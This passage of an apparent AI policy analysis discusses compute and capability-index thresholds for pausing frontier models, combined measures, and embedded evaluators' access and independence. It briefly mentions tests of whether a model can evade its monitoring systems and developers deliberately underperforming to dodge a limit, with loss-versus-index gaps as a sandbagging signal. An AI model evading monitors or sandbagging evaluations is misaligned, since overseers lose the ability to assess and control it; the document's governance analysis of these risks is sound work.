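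Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below that figure, many of them far below. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. The threshold no longer picks out the most capable models, though a company may still have duties under the laws because of another, larger model.

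Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If methods improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again, and each cut would cover more small developers unless the law exempted them.

No law or bill appears to use a composite index as its threshold. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can also consider benchmarks when assessing other models, but the Act doesn't specify an index or a score.

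Lawmakers have good reasons to hesitate before tying a law to the ECI. Epoch AI, a private organization, decides which benchmarks go into the index and when to re-fit it. If a law referred to whatever version of the ECI was current, Epoch AI could change who has to comply by adding a benchmark. A law could avoid this by having a public agency adopt a fixed version and update it on a schedule, but the agency would need staff who can run the tests.

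Lawmakers could also keep compute as the measure but apply it to research instead of individual models. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would restrict how much computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, halving research compute while keeping labor the same slows progress by about 27%.

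A limit on capability research would give companies an incentive to relabel it as safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield's definition therefore counts doubtful cases as capability research. The simplest version of the limit would count everything a company does, but that would also limit its safety research.

### Combined measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan doesn't want to replace a loss limit with an index limit. The proposal, as 机器之心 and Faisal describe it, combines several measures:

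- pretraining loss, as an early warning
- a capability score after all training, such as the ECI
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved

The last two address dangers that neither loss nor an index can show.

The effect of combining two measures depends on whether a model must cross one limit or both to trigger a pause. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. Both models would be paused if crossing either limit were enough, but neither would be if a model had to cross both. Requiring both also lets a developer avoid a pause by deliberately underperforming on whichever measure is easier to manipulate. The either-limit rule is safer against such cheating but will hold back more models that pose no special risk.

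Comparing a model's loss with its index score can also help auditors decide which models to examine. If a model has a very low loss but a mediocre index score, weak testing might explain the gap. The model might also have had little reinforcement learning for its size, as GPT-4.5 did, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sandbagging.

Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to investigate by checking the figures and testing unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them. Kaplan also mentions an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that companies should wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait would give evaluators time to test a model before it could help build the next one.

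Evaluators embedded in an AI company could close most of the loopholes in an index limit. They could see which models exist, repeat the tests at full effort and compare the test setup with the one the company's researchers use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

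Evaluators' independence is another weak point. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines a standard for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop a company from using future access as leverage over evaluators.

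A limit would give companies more reason to use their leverage over evaluators. An evaluator who reports that a model is over the limit could make the company lose months of work, and a company that picks its own evaluators can invite someone else next time. To remove that pressure, a regulator or a joint body would have to choose and pay the evaluators.
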